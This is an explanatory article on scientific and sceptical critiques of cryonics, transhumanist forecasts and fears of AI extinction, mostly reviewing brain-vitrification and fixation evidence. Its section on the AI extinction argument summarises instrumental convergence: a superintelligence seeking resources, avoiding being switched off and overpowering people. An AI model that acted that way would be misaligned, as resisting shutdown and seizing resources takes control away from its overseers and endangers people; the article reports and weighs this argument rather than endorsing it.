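# Sceptical critiques of cryonics, transhumanist forecasts and existential risk from AI

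## What is being criticised, and by whom?

Cryonics is the storage of legally dead people at very low temperature in the hope that future technology can revive them. Transhumanism is the view that people should use technology to exceed human biological limits, including ageing and death, and its adherents have forecast when this will become possible, often giving dates. The third idea is that artificial intelligence (AI) poses an existential risk, meaning a risk of human extinction or of permanent loss of humanity's prospects. Scientists and public intellectuals have argued against cryonics since the 1960s, and some of them later criticised transhumanism and the fear of AI. The proponents of these ideas overlap considerably but are not a single group.

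### What a cryonics provider does

Two American nonprofits dominate the field. Fred and Linda Chamberlain founded the Alcor Life Extension Foundation, now in Scottsdale, Arizona, in 1972. Robert Ettinger, whose book started the movement, founded the Cryonics Institute in Michigan in 1976. A customer signs up while alive and usually pays through a life insurance policy that names the provider as beneficiary. According to Observer's *The Executive Who Sells Cryonics to the Ultra-Wealthy Chasing Immortality* (2026), Alcor charges roughly $220,000 to preserve a whole body or $80,000 for the head alone (neuropreservation), plus dues of at least $100 a month. Part of the money goes into an endowment whose interest pays for cooling. The first cryonics societies instead billed relatives, who generally stopped paying after a year or two, and only one of the bodies frozen before 1974 is still in storage.

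Providers may start only after a declaration of legal death. Their main problem from then on is ischaemia, a lack of blood flow that damages the brain within minutes at body temperature. Alcor therefore sends a team to wait near a dying member, for up to a week according to Smithsonian magazine. Song and Dever's *Brain Freeze* describes the next steps from the proponents' side. The team cools the body, compresses the chest to keep blood moving and injects an anti-clotting drug. It then connects the body to a heart bypass machine and replaces the blood with a clear solution.

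After the blood is removed, the body receives a cryoprotectant, a chemical that suppresses ice formation but is toxic at high concentration. Growing ice crystals would otherwise pull water out of cells and crush the connections between them. If enough cryoprotectant replaces the water in tissue, the tissue cools into a glass-like solid without ice, a process cryobiologists call vitrification. Song and Dever say the body receives the cryoprotectant before it travels to Arizona in dry ice, but according to Smithsonian magazine this happens after it arrives. Finally, Alcor lowers the body into a dewar, a large vacuum flask of liquid nitrogen at −196 °C.

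Chemistry nearly stops at the temperature of liquid nitrogen. Song and Dever use the rule of thumb that reaction rates halve with every drop of 10 °C, and they count 22 halvings to reach that temperature. Since 2²² is about 4.2 million, decay that would ordinarily take one second takes about 48 days. The technical dispute is mostly about the state of the brain when it goes into storage, and whether anyone could ever revive it.

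Nobody has revived a cryopreserved person, or any complex animal that went through the full procedure. Alcor's chief executive, James Arrowood, described revival to Observer as "the lottery ticket". Proponents reply that the ability to revive someone today is the wrong test. The computer scientist Ralph Merkle proposed the criterion of information-theoretic death, which occurs when no technology could infer, from what remains, the structures that encode a person. Many proponents locate those structures in the connectome, the map of connections between a brain's neurons. On their view, a brain full of dead cells may still hold a person if that map can still be read.

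Most cryonicists hope that future doctors will repair the original body or brain. Others hope for mind uploading, which means simulating a particular person's brain on a computer. Because uploading would not require living tissue, some researchers treat the brain with a fixative, a chemical that locks its proteins in place. No one knows how to undo the effects. The start-up Nectome proposed to do this to terminally ill patients under anaesthesia, and Fortune (2018) reported that the procedure would kill them. MIT's Media Lab ended a subcontract with Nectome after press coverage of the company's marketing.

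Cryonics is practised on a small scale. Observer reported in March 2026 that Alcor had about 1,600 members and 250 people in storage, while the reference publisher EBSCO puts the number stored that year at more than 260. The Cryonics Institute (2024) counted 2,255 members and 264 people in storage at the start of December 2024, and has since reported 2,322 and 278. Tomorrow Biostasis, a Berlin company that began in 2020, has more than 750 members and 20 people in storage, but these figures deserve less trust because they come from CryoComparisons, an anonymous and undated website. Together the three hold roughly 550 people, not counting those at KrioRus in Russia and a few smaller providers. Fortune (2024) put the worldwide total at around 500, and another estimate for the same year is about 600.

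The membership figures are not strictly comparable, because Alcor counts only people who have completed the legal and financial arrangements. Alcor's growth is easier to follow in its own records of the dead. The journalist Wendy Grossman recalled in *The immortality cult, cryonics, and the Arizona way of death* (The Skeptic, August 2026) that Alcor had 79 people in storage when she visited in 2008. By the end of 2021 it had 189.

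### The transhumanist forecasts

Radical life extension is the forecast that medicine will learn to repair the damage of ageing, so that people can live for centuries or indefinitely. Its best-known advocate, the British researcher Aubrey de Grey, treats ageing as an engineering problem in which researchers identify each kind of damage and then find a way to fix it. This forecast has attracted more money than cryonics has. Observer cites a Wall Street Journal analysis which found that very rich investors have put about $5 billion into longevity over 25 years.

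Molecular nanotechnology is the forecast that engineers will build molecule-sized machines that assemble or repair objects by putting atoms where a design requires them. K. Eric Drexler, an American engineer, popularised it in *Engines of Creation* (1986). The forecast goes well beyond what most laboratories call nanotechnology today, such as very fine powders and coatings. Mind uploading, a related forecast, would require a scan of an entire brain, a computer able to run the result, and a correct theory of which details of the brain matter.

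The singularity is a predicted period in which technology, driven by machine intelligence, improves too fast for people to foresee or follow. The British mathematician I. J. Good gave the core argument in 1965. If people can build a machine that is better than they are at designing machines, that machine can design a still better one, and each improvement makes the next possible. Vernor Vinge, a computer scientist and novelist, popularised the term with a 1993 essay in which he expected the means to create superhuman intelligence within thirty years. The inventor Ray Kurzweil extrapolated exponential trends in computing and, in *The Singularity Is Near* (2005), predicted that the singularity would come in 2045.

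### The argument that AI could cause extinction

A superintelligence, a machine far better than the best humans at almost every intellectual task, would not necessarily share human goals. Proponents base this claim on the orthogonality thesis, which holds that almost any level of intelligence can go with almost any goal. They add that nobody knows how to write human values down as a precise target, or how to verify which goal a trained machine has acquired.

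Instrumental convergence is the claim that very different goals give a machine the same reasons to gain resources and avoid being switched off, because it will probably pursue any goal better with more resources and will fail if someone switches it off. A superintelligence with such reasons would come into conflict with people and win. Human deaths might be a side effect, much as animals die when farmers clear a forest. The argument does not require the machine to be conscious or to hate anyone.

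The philosopher Nick Bostrom named both theses in 2012 and based the book *Superintelligence* (2014) on them. Critics have disputed every step of the argument: whether such a machine is possible or near, whether it would have fixed goals of its own, whether people would give it the means to act, and whether anyone can attach a meaningful probability to the outcome.

### How the three came to be criticised together

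Lepore (2010) recounts in *The Iceman* that Ettinger, a Michigan physics teacher, dated his interest in immortality to a science fiction story he read in 1931. He circulated *The Prospect of Immortality* privately in 1962, and a commercial edition followed in 1964. By then biologists could freeze and revive single cells, and Ettinger thought that doing the same with whole people was largely a matter of scale. He imagined that "huge surgeon-machines" would repair the damage from freezing, and that they might work on a brain for centuries, molecule by molecule. He expected freezing people to become standard practice within about five years.

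Drexler explained how such a machine might work, which Ettinger had not done. *Engines of Creation* included a chapter on cryonics, and its publication partly explains why Alcor grew from 50 members in 1985 to 300 in 1990. Merkle later argued that tissue in liquid nitrogen does not deteriorate even over centuries, and that a mature nanotechnology should restore health in all but the most extreme cases, so a person whom medicine cannot save can choose storage and wait. Anyone who thought Drexler's machines unworkable now had a reason to reject cryonics too, or at least its main plan for repair. At a nanotechnology conference in 2007, an organiser told Grossman that molecular tools were essential for curing the "whole-body frostbite" of stored people.

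The Extropians combined these ideas into a programme. Max More, a philosopher, and Tom Bell, a lawyer who wrote as T. O. Morrow, started the magazine *Extropy* in California in 1988, and an email list followed a few years later. Its readers discussed unlimited lifespans, uploading, nanotechnology and machine intelligence as parts of one future. More later ran Alcor. Bostrom, the economist Robin Hanson and the young, self-taught Eliezer Yudkowsky all wrote on the list. Yudkowsky co-founded the Singularity Institute for Artificial Intelligence in 2000. He at first wanted to bring about superintelligence as soon as possible, and only later came to see it as a mortal danger. Bostrom's 2002 paper on existential risks appeared in a periodical that had begun as the *Journal of Transhumanism*.

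The overlap in people is easy to document. Wikipedia's *List of people who arranged for cryonics* includes Bostrom, de Grey, Drexler, Hanson, Kurzweil, Merkle and More. Alcor's *Cryonics magazine* (2015) profiled a member who had worked at the Singularity Institute and then for the investor Peter Thiel. Max Marty also surveyed 244 people involved in cryonics. According to the Cryonics Society's *13 Surprising Things We’ve Learned About Cryonicists*, large fractions of them identified as transhumanists or rationalists, and they ranked advanced AI among the greatest threats to humanity. However, Marty recruited mostly through online cryonics communities, and the Cryonics Society is an advocacy group, so the survey reflects the views of enthusiasts rather than the whole membership.

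Critics now group these ideas under the acronym TESCREAL, which the computer scientist Timnit Gebru and the philosopher Émile Torres coined for transhumanism, Extropianism, singularitarianism, cosmism, rationalism, effective altruism and longtermism. Rationalism here means an online movement for better reasoning, effective altruism is a movement for doing the most good with limited money, and longtermism is the view that the welfare of people in the far future should weigh heavily in present decisions. *The Skeptic* applies the acronym to the topics, including uploading and cryonics, that the science writer Ed Regis had treated as comedy a generation earlier in *Great Mambo Chicken and the Transhuman Condition*.

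Many people who have worried about AI did not come to the subject through cryonics or transhumanism. Alan Turing said in 1951, before anyone had seriously proposed cryonics, that people should expect machines to take control at some stage. Geoffrey Hinton and Yoshua Bengio, who did much to create modern machine learning, began to worry late, having come from academic research on neural networks. Both signed a 2023 statement by the Center for AI Safety, an American nonprofit, that placed the risk of extinction from AI alongside pandemics and nuclear war. Some ties to the older circles remain, however. Sam Altman of OpenAI, who also signed, had paid a deposit to Nectome, a brain-preservation company.

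The ideas are also logically independent. Even if cryonics failed completely, a superintelligence would be no less dangerous. Kurzweil expects the singularity and mostly welcomes it. Hanson has arranged to be cryonically preserved, but has argued for years against the idea that a single AI could suddenly outgrow the rest of the world.

### Who the critics are

Cryobiologists, who study the effects of cold on living tissue, were among the first professional opponents of cryonics. From 1982 to 2018 the Society for Cryobiology refused membership to people who practised cryonics, which it has described as "an act of speculation or hope, not science". Cryobiologists are experts on the damage that freezing does, but their expertise is much less relevant to what technology a century from now could reconstruct from damaged tissue.

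Michael Hendricks, a neuroscientist at McGill University, told Observer that he could count on one hand the neuroscientists who take cryonics seriously. This is his impression and isn't based on a survey. Physicians are more divided than his remark might suggest. In *Physician estimates of the feasibility of preserving the dying for future revival*, McKenzie (2026) asked 334 American physicians how likely it was that preservation under ideal conditions would keep enough neural information for revival. The median estimate was 25.5%. When asked whether preservation would enable revival, 47.0% called it somewhat or very implausible, and 27.9% found it plausible. However, most physicians know little about freezing or how memory is stored, and actual cases seldom come near ideal conditions.

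Leading AI researchers disagree about the risk of extinction. Yann LeCun, who shared the 2018 Turing Award with Hinton and Bengio, dismisses their fear of it. Gebru objects that talk of extinction draws attention away from people whom AI systems harm now. Among philosophers, John Searle denied that running a program is enough to produce a mind, which would mean that an uploaded person is not a person, and David Thorstad has criticised the arguments that a singularity is coming.

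The sceptics' movement consists of societies and magazines that investigate paranormal and pseudoscientific claims. Grossman founded one of the magazines, *The Skeptic*, in Britain. Michael Shermer, who founded the American magazine *Skeptic*, has argued that freezing ruins the brain. The remaining critics are journalists and other public intellectuals. Among them are the psychologist Steven Pinker, who doubts that an intelligent machine would want to dominate anyone, and Adam Becker, a science writer with a doctorate in astrophysics, whose *More Everything Forever* (2025) attacks Silicon Valley's visions of the future as a group. The historian Jill Lepore's profile of Ettinger is good evidence about the man and his warehouse, but when she writes that thawing a frozen corpse yields "mush", she is repeating what she takes to be the scientific consensus.

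### Five kinds of critique

A critic may call a claim impossible, improbable, untested, badly motivated or harmful, and the evidence needed differs each time.

The strongest charge is that a claim is impossible, because it requires showing that a law of nature or logic rules the claim out. The biochemist Kenneth Storey made this charge in 2004, when he said that cryonicists were proposing to overturn the laws of physics and chemistry. The failure of every present method does not prove impossibility. Other critics accept that a claim could come true but think it improbable, and they usually argue this by listing everything that has to go right. For a cryonics customer, the team must arrive in time, the cryoprotectant must reach the whole brain, the provider must stay solvent, the repair technology must be developed, and someone must choose to use it. If each of these had an even chance, independently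 of the others, all five would happen about 3% of the time. Proponents often accept a figure of that order and answer that a small chance is worth paying for when the alternative is certain death.

A claim is untested when nobody has the observations that would decide it. Ettinger expected to be revived in fifty to two hundred years, so cryonics customers must pay before they can see whether revival works. Extinction by AI is even harder to test, since no one would be left to observe it. The lack of tests is a reason to doubt confident claims on either side, including the claim that revival will never happen.

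Some critics attribute these beliefs to fear of death, to profit, or to a need that religion used to meet. Hendricks told Observer that Alcor makes its money from a good market among the rich for "techno-sounding magic beans". Philosophers use the term "debunking argument" for an argument that a belief is unjustified because of what causes people to hold it. Such an argument can show that believers have poor grounds, but not that the belief is false, since someone who fears death may still be right about the chemistry. It also requires evidence about believers' motives. Most of Marty's respondents did not describe themselves as terrified of dying, although people are not always good judges of their own motives.

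The charge of harm concerns what happens when people believe, sell or fund something, and it can apply to a true claim as well as a false one. Critics say that cryonics harms dying customers and their families, and that concern about AI risk draws attention away from people who are being harmed now. Those who warn of AI risk make the same charge against their critics, because if the warnings are right, complacency could lead to far more deaths than alarm. Critics also combine different kinds of charge. William Jarvis, an American campaigner against health fraud, wrote that cryonics might be a suitable subject for research but that marketing an unproven method to the public is quackery. He was calling cryonics untested and its sale harmful, while leaving open whether it could ever work.

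## Does preservation at low temperature destroy the brain?

Michael Shermer (2001) made the best-known case that low-temperature preservation destroys the brain in *Nano Nonsense & Cryonics*, a column for *Scientific American*. He told readers to thaw a can of frozen strawberries. Water crystallises inside each cell and ruptures the membrane, he wrote, so the contents ooze out on thawing and leave mush. He added, "This is your brain on cryonics." The cryobiologist Arthur Rowe compared reviving a frozen person to turning hamburger back into a cow. Cryonics Archive's *Notable Quotes*, a page of Alcor's replies to its critics, traces Rowe's remark to at least 1986, when *Omni* magazine printed it. Kenneth Storey went further on American television in 2002, saying that every cell in Alcor's stored bodies breaks and that even the DNA does not survive.

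The surgical oncologist David Gorski raised two objections that do not depend on ice damage. Writing for Science-Based Medicine, a website that examines medical claims, he argued that ischaemia severely and permanently damages the brain within a few minutes, and that nobody has frozen a decent-sized mammal and revived it. The frozen embryos from fertility clinics that proponents often cite usually have only eight cells. If researchers cannot yet freeze and revive a healthy living animal, Gorski saw no reason to expect success with a dead person. He conceded that cryonics breaks no well-accepted law of physics.

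### How freezing injures tissue

Ben Best, then president of the Cryonics Institute, replied in the comments under Shermer's column that Shermer had described freezing wrongly. An ice crystal needs something to start on, such as a speck of solid matter, and ice forms outside the cells first because the fluid there contains more of these starting points. The ice takes up water and leaves the salt behind, so the remaining fluid becomes saltier and draws water out of the cells by osmosis. The cells shrink, and eventually the growing ice crushes them or the concentrated salt breaks their membranes. According to Biostasis' *A Skeptic's Guide to Cryonics* (2013), ice bursts cells from within only if cooling is so rapid that the water inside freezes before it can escape. This is roughly what Shermer described, but a human head cools much too slowly for it to happen.

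Best explained the mechanism more accurately than Shermer, but his account gives little reason to think a frozen brain survives intact, since a crushed membrane leaks just as a burst one does. *Honey, I shrunk the brain*, a detailed critique of recent work in the field, describes electron micrographs of rabbit brains that were treated with glycerol, an older cryoprotectant, and then slowly frozen. The micrographs show large ice cavities that grossly distort the tissue. Shermer's conclusion was therefore reasonable for people stored without enough cryoprotectant, even though his explanation was wrong.

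Storey's version is much harder to defend. Cryonics Archive notes that researchers learned much of what they know about Alzheimer's disease from banked brains frozen without cryoprotectant, sometimes hours after death. If freezing destroyed every molecule, those brains would have been useless. However, surviving molecules are weak evidence about the state of the connectome.

Alcor's main complaint was that Shermer had attacked a method it no longer used. It had adopted vitrification in 2000, and Ralph Merkle, then on its board, wrote to *Scientific American* to say so. Alcor's magazine *Cryonics* (2001) printed Shermer's e-mailed reply, in which he said he knew about vitrification but had left it out because he had only 800 words and the process was so new. He added that even FM-2030, the transhumanist whose preserved head he had written about, had not benefited from it. The magazine accused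 him of lying. That accusation is harsh for an omission made to save space, but readers did need to know about vitrification to judge the strawberry comparison.

Shermer (2002) returned to the subject in his e-mail newsletter after the body of the baseball player Ted Williams went to Alcor. He called his own remarks "flippant" and published the longer draft of his column, in which he mentions vitrification as a new technique that avoids freezing damage. He also printed a letter from Steve Harris, a member of *Skeptic*'s board who had signed up for cryonics. Harris wrote that synapses, the contact points through which neurons signal, are reasonably but not perfectly intact in cryopreserved brains, which are "not mush either". According to Cryonics Archive, Shermer acknowledged in a column called "Cryonics Redux" that the strawberry comparison may not have been appropriate. In the longer draft,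 as in the published column, he still calls success "exceptionally unlikely".

### Vitrification and the damage it causes

Vitrification prevents ice damage because the water molecules left among the cryoprotectant cannot easily form crystals. Best (2008), in *Scientific Justification of Cryonics Practice*, cites a rabbit kidney that researchers vitrified at −135 °C, rewarmed and transplanted. It kept the animal alive as its only kidney. Best says it could have done so indefinitely, but the researchers killed the rabbit after 48 days, according to the blogger ciphergoth in *Martinenaite and Tavenier on cryonics*. In 2023 John Bischof's group at the University of Minnesota transplanted vitrified rat kidneys, which Nautilus' *Can the Brain Survive Cryonic Sleep?* calls the first vitrified organs to sustain normal function after transplant. These results answer only part of Gorski's challenge.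 A kidney is far larger and more complex than an embryo, but the animals that received the kidneys were never frozen themselves.

Vitrification also does damage of its own. The first problem is toxicity. In *Functional recovery of the adult murine hippocampus after cryopreservation by vitrification*, German, Akdaş and colleagues (2026) soaked slices of mouse brain in a mixture of three solvents and a polymer. Preventing all ice during cooling took at least 58 grams of these chemicals per 100 millilitres of solution. At 59 grams, the slices afterwards consumed oxygen at 78% of the rate of fresh tissue, but at 65 grams the rate fell to 46%. Cooling to −196 °C added almost nothing to this loss, so the chemicals did most of the measurable harm to metabolism.

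This trade-off is worse for larger pieces of tissue, which cool and warm more slowly and so need more cryoprotectant to stay free of ice. Cooling time grows roughly with the square of thickness, so a block of tissue 3.5 centimetres thick would take about 10,000 times as long to cool as one of German's 350-micrometre slices. *Cryopreservation of brain cell structure*, a review of 97 studies, reports a similar limit for methods that rely on extremely fast cooling, which preserve tissue excellently but only to a shallow depth.

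Cryoprotectant has to reach the tissue of a whole brain through the blood vessels, which dehydrates the tissue. The blood–brain barrier, the tight lining of the brain's vessels, lets water through much faster than cryoprotectant. M22, the mixture Alcor uses, has about 100 times the osmotic concentration of blood plasma, so water rushes out of the brain before much cryoprotectant can get in. The brain loses half its weight or more and pulls away from the skull. Practitioners currently take this shrinkage as a sign that the procedure went well, because it shows that the solution reached the tissue.

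Cracking can occur later in cooling, after tissue has turned to glass at around −130 °C and can no longer flow to relieve stress. As the tissue cools further to the temperature of liquid nitrogen, different parts contract at different rates, which can fracture organs. Many of the people already stored in liquid nitrogen probably have fractures. Cryonics Society's *FutureNews* (2026) reports that Tomorrow Biostasis presented a whole-body storage system in September 2026 that keeps people at about −140 °C to reduce this problem. Sceptics now discuss these details too. The podcast Skeptoid, for example, explains vitrification and lists fractures alongside ice among the obstacles.

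This assumes that the cryoprotectant reaches the tissue. After ischaemia, clots and swelling close many of the smallest vessels, so the regions they supply receive too little of it. Those regions freeze, so a single brain can contain both glass and ice.

### Recovery in slices of mouse brain

Until recently nobody had shown that adult brain tissue could work normally after vitrification. Japanese researchers had recorded some electrical activity in cat brains stored for years at −20 °C, but those experiments remain controversial, and freezing causes an obvious loss of synapses. An earlier test on vitrified rat brain slices had measured the balance of potassium and sodium inside the cells, which shows whether their membranes still work but not whether neurons can signal to each other.

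German and colleagues, who work mainly at the University of Erlangen-Nuremberg, tested signalling directly in slices of the hippocampus, a region essential for forming new memories. They raised the concentration of cryoprotectant in steps, which limited how much the cells shrank, and then laid the slices over a copper cylinder chilled with liquid nitrogen, which cooled them at an estimated 130 °C per second. They stored the slices for ten minutes to seven days, then rewarmed them at about 80 °C per second and washed out the cryoprotectant in steps.

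The tissue recovered much of its function. Under the electron microscope, some mitochondria, which supply cells with energy, were swollen just after the chemicals were removed, but the slices looked normal within hours. Neurons received spontaneous signals from their neighbours as often as neurons in fresh slices did. They also showed long-term potentiation, a lasting strengthening of a synapse after intense stimulation, which neuroscientists widely regard as a basis of learning and memory.

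The experiment shows that long-term potentiation can survive vitrification, but not that it survives at full strength. At the best-studied synapse in the hippocampus, stimulation raised the response to 158% of its starting level in fresh slices and to 138% in vitrified ones, so the average increase was about a third smaller after vitrification. If vitrification had no effect, a difference at least this large would appear by chance about 7% of the time (P = 0.072). By convention this is not statistically significant, but there were only eight fresh slices and seven vitrified ones. The published averages and errors imply a 95% confidence interval from an advantage of 2 percentage points for vitrified slices to a deficit of 41.

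Other measurements also differed from normal. One type of neuron needed more current before it fired, and responses at the best-studied synapse grew less than usual during a brief burst of signals. At a second synapse, however, long-term potentiation was stronger after vitrification than before, at 148% against 125%. German and colleagues call the recovery "near-physiological", which seems fair if "near" allows for these differences. *Cryopreservation of human cortical organoids using vitrification* reports that organoids, small clusters of human brain-like tissue grown in a laboratory, showed similar electrical activity whether or not they had been vitrified.

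Acute brain slices deteriorate within 10 to 15 hours regardless of treatment, so German's team could not look for delayed damage. They also could not check whether the mouse's memories had survived, because a slice has no behaviour to test.

### Whole mouse brains

German's team then tried the whole brain, leaving it inside the skull of a dead mouse and pumping cryoprotectant through the main artery. Gradual loading had worked for slices, but it shrank two whole brains to about 45% of their normal mass and made them concave, and the team could find no synaptic response in them. Pumping in the full-strength solution at once reduced the loss, but brains still shrank to 56%.

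The team next alternated the full-strength solution with one containing no cryoprotectant, which let some water back in between doses. Enough cycles could keep a brain at its normal size, but it then swelled dangerously when they removed the chemicals. They settled on a compromise that left the brain at about 70% of its normal mass, and stored these brains at −140 °C for one to eight days.

Only one run in three produced tissue fit for testing. In the others, the solution had spread poorly or the team detected no electrical activity. In the successful runs, the researchers sliced the hippocampus and found long-term potentiation of 125%, the same as in fresh tissue from that part of the hippocampus. Responses to brief bursts of signals were much weaker than normal. German and colleagues acknowledge that these figures "may reflect best-case scenarios", because they took measurements only from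 the successful runs.

These experiments vitrified a mammal's brain and recovered working circuits from it, which weakens any claim that vitrification necessarily destroys those circuits. They did not revive a brain or a mouse. The team had to remove part of the skull, and it measured activity only in slices cut afterwards. A human brain weighs about 3,000 times as much as a mouse's, and German and colleagues warn against applying their results directly to large organs. They add that the study has limited bearing on cryonics because the mice had not undergone the changes that accompany an ordinary death.

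German has a professional interest in the subject and co-wrote a 2025 article on the moral psychology of cryonics. He has been more hopeful outside the paper. Lifespan Research Institute quotes him as saying that the method could be an option for space travel or for people with currently incurable diseases.

### Rabbit brains and the brain of L. Stephen Coles

The most direct evidence about a human brain comes from 21st Century Medicine, the California company behind M22. Greg Fahy, a cryobiologist there, helped to develop vitrification for organs. In *Ultrastructural and Histological Cryopreservation of Mammalian Brains by Vitrification*, a preprint that had not yet been peer reviewed, Fahy and colleagues (2026) examined the structure of brains without first treating them with a fixative. They did not test whether the tissue could still function.

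In the first experiment, the team filled rabbit brains with the cryoprotectant M22 for an hour, vitrified and rewarmed them, and then fixed them for microscopy with the M22 still inside. The researchers saw no ice damage, but the brains had shrunk so much that fine detail was distorted and hard to make out. The team washed some of the M22 out of other rabbit brains before fixing them, to see whether normal structure would reappear. When the concentration was reduced to 3 moles per litre, neurons looked much more normal and synapses were easy to identify. At 1 mole per litre, some neurons had "exploded", which the researchers attribute to water entering the cells faster than the remaining M22 could leave.

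Fahy and colleagues report that they can now prevent this injury even when they wash out all of the M22, but they have not yet published the evidence. So far, the rabbit experiments show only that some of the shrinkage is reversible, not that a vitrified brain can return to its full size intact.

The human tissue came from L. Stephen Coles, a researcher on ageing and a friend of Fahy's, who died of cancer at 73 and had asked for samples of his brain to be used in this research. He had been short of oxygen for two days before his legal death, and his brain, though kept cold, then went three hours without blood flow before perfusion with M22 began. The team took small samples from the outer layer of the brain, plunged them into liquid nitrogen and stored them for four years. No ice formed in the samples during cooling or warming. Electron microscopy showed shrunken, dark tissue in which cells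 and synapses seemed mostly intact. When the team partly diluted the M22 in other samples, cells regained their usual shapes.

*Honey, I shrunk the brain* points out that Fahy's team examined the rehydrated human samples only with a light microscope, which cannot resolve the finest connections. The team used an electron microscope, which can resolve them, only on human samples that were still shrunken, where compression could hide torn membranes. Nobody can therefore tell from these images whether the connectome in that part of Coles's brain is still traceable. The critic asks for tests that trace connections through randomly chosen parts of a preserved brain. Choosing the parts at random would also remove the suspicion that researchers have picked out their best images.

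The Coles samples are good evidence that M22 can reach parts of the human brain even after hours without blood flow. They are much weaker evidence about what slow cooling and deep storage do to the whole organ, partly because a sample small enough to plunge into liquid nitrogen cools much faster than a whole head.

Fahy and colleagues declared no competing interest, but Alcor uses M22, and The Alcor Podcast describes the study as "an extraordinary collaboration with Alcor". The critic also has a preferred method, since he has proposed chemical fixation as a route to revival. Each side would gain if its own method became standard, though this doesn't make the micrographs less real. The preprint's abstract also admits, awkwardly for proponents, that direct evidence for the feasibility of human cryopreservation had been lacking until then. Merkle had told *Scientific American* 25 years earlier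 that Alcor's process was "effectively eliminating ice formation".

### Fixing the brain first

Aldehyde-stabilised cryopreservation avoids most of the shrinkage by chemically fixing the brain first. An operator pumps glutaraldehyde, a strong fixative, through the blood vessels, which stops decay but kills the cells. Because this stabilises the structure, the operator can add cryoprotectant gradually, with a detergent that opens the blood–brain barrier, and then vitrify the brain without dehydrating it.

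McIntyre and Fahy published the method in 2015, when both worked at 21st Century Medicine. The Brain Preservation Foundation, a nonprofit that had offered prizes for preserving the connectome, sent the neuroscientist Kenneth Hayworth to check it. *Aldehyde Stabilized Cryopreserved Rabbit Brain Evaluation Images* records that the procedure began with glutaraldehyde flowing into the arteries of a live rabbit. Hayworth watched the brain go into storage at −135 °C, confirmed the next day that it had become solid glass, and watched the samples being prepared for microscopy. The foundation awarded its prize for small mammals in 2016 and its prize for large mammals, for a pig's brain, in 2018.

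Aurelia Song, a co-founder of Nectome, and her colleagues have since adapted the method into a protocol meant to be compatible with physician-assisted death. They used it to preserve whole pig brains, as they report in another preprint, *Ultrastructural preservation of a whole large mammal brain* (Song and colleagues, 2026). The samples they examined kept their fine structure remarkably well. The researchers did not recover brain activity or memory, as Future Timeline (2026) notes, and the method does not aim to.

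The choice of method therefore depends on how a proponent hopes to be revived. Fixation has by far the best evidence for mind uploading, but it adds another kind of damage if the original brain is to be repaired. Cryonics Archive's *Does Cryonics Offer False Hope?* describes this to Alcor's members as a choice between better pictures and better biological viability, and explains that Alcor has traditionally worked towards viability. German's results give that policy some support, at least in a mouse, but Alcor cannot currently claim both advantages for the same brain.

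### What reaches the storage tank

Laboratory brains start out healthy, but a person who dies of cancer or heart failure has often had poor circulation for hours or days. Gorski's objection about ischaemia matters most for these patients. His figure of a few minutes is the point after which present-day medicine can no longer restore a warm brain to health. It does not mean that the brain's structure disappears in that time. Cold also extends the limit considerably. German and colleagues cite an experiment in which dogs recovered without brain damage from 60 to 120 minutes of clinical death under profound hypothermia, but the experimenters controlled the timing of death and cooling, which a cryonics team usually cannot do.

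In his 2002 letter, Harris supported the proponents' case by writing that researchers can grow living cells from human brains eight hours after death. One of Shermer's readers replied in Shermer (2002), *Art of the hoax/Science Fraud/Cryonics feedback*, that these cells are not necessarily neurons, and that memory depends on networks rather than isolated cells. The reader was right that surviving cells are poor evidence about memory. Evidence about the networks is more useful, and it is discouraging but not decisive. Neuroscientists who map connectomes generally avoid autopsied brains because the fine structure is poorly preserved after death, according to Harvard's department of molecular and cellular biology (Harvard MCB). *Cryopreservation of aldehyde-fixed whole brains* (2026) compared grey matter from a donated human brain before and after storage at −20 °C. The cold had added no visible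 damage, but both sets of samples showed the kinds of change that normally follow death.

Ischaemia also makes Shermer's objection about ice relevant again. Mike Darwin writes in *Decompacting Identity* that cryoprotection in today's patients is "suboptimal" and that large amounts of ice form. He is a former president of Alcor, so he has no obvious reason to exaggerate the problem. If he is right, Merkle's claim to have effectively eliminated ice describes what the procedure can do under good conditions, which many people in storage did not have. People frozen before 2000 did not receive vitrification at all.

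The objections therefore grow stronger from brain slices to whole brains to cryonics patients. In a thin slice of mouse brain, good technique prevents ice, dehydration and cracking, but there is still a moderate loss of function, probably caused mostly by the chemicals. A whole animal brain can also avoid ice, but without fixation it shrinks severely, and researchers have restored activity afterwards only in pieces of mouse brain, in a minority of attempts. Gorski is right that nobody has revived a mammal after storage in this state. A typical cryonics patient's brain suffers damage before cooling begins, uneven perfusion, some ice, shrinkage, and probably fractures in liquid nitrogen. The mush and hamburger comparisons are wrong for the best-preserved tissue, and nobody has shown that the damage in a typical patient erases what a future repairer would need. But the best laboratory results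 come from brains in far better condition than most customers' brains will be when the team arrives.

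## Could a preserved person ever be revived?

Michael Hendricks, a neuroscientist at McGill, argued against revival in *The False Science of Cryonics*, a September 2015 essay in MIT Technology Review. The New York Times had just reported on Kim Suozzi, a young woman with a background in neuroscience whose brain Alcor preserved after she died of cancer. Hendricks's main argument was that even a perfect map of a brain's connections would leave out most of what anyone would need to recreate the person. This argument doesn't depend on damage from ice or chemicals.

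### A map of a worm's brain

His example was *Caenorhabditis elegans*, a roundworm about a millimetre long. It has 302 neurons, and biologists had known for about 30 years how they all connect. Hendricks wrote that if anyone could upload or even roughly simulate a brain, it should be this one, yet the map is not enough to do it. A synapse on the map shows that one neuron may influence another, but reveals little about how.

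Hendricks extended the point to people, in passages that a commenter quoted under a post by Ruzeil (2015) on the forum LessWrong. He wrote that memories consist of subtle chemical changes, states of gene regulation and the positions of molecules within each cell, and that such details do not average out in a large brain. He added that nobody was preserving them in dead tissue and that no existing technology could read them.

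Kenneth Hayworth, the neuroscientist who checked the fixed rabbit brains for the Brain Preservation Foundation, agreed with Hendricks about the companies. In *Ken Hayworth's personal response to MIT Technology Review article*, he called Alcor "highly-suspect" and wanted every provider to stop selling until it had shown in an animal that its method preserves fine structure across the whole brain. But he thought Hendricks had drawn the wrong conclusion from the worm. In his view, the worm is hard to simulate because biologists don't yet know how each type of worm neuron and synapse behaves. They could learn this from other worms, then use it to interpret the wiring of a particular one. Researchers can already do something similar in the mammalian retina, where they know what many types of cell do. Electron microscope images also give some indication of how strong a synapse is.

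Hayworth also pointed out that copying an image-recognition network's connection strengths to another computer copies its ability to recognise objects, even if the copy is slightly imprecise. This analogy assumes that brains also store everything they have learned in their connection strengths, which Hendricks disputes. Engineers design artificial networks to work this way, but nobody has established that brains do.

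Hendricks replied in the comments that simulating the worm is possible in principle and that he had no objection to research on preserving tissue. He gave an example of a memory that a wiring map might miss. When worms learn to avoid a taste, a particular form of the insulin receptor moves to certain synapses, and he knew of no evidence that the connections themselves change. He conceded that, as far as he knew, nobody had checked this with an electron microscope.

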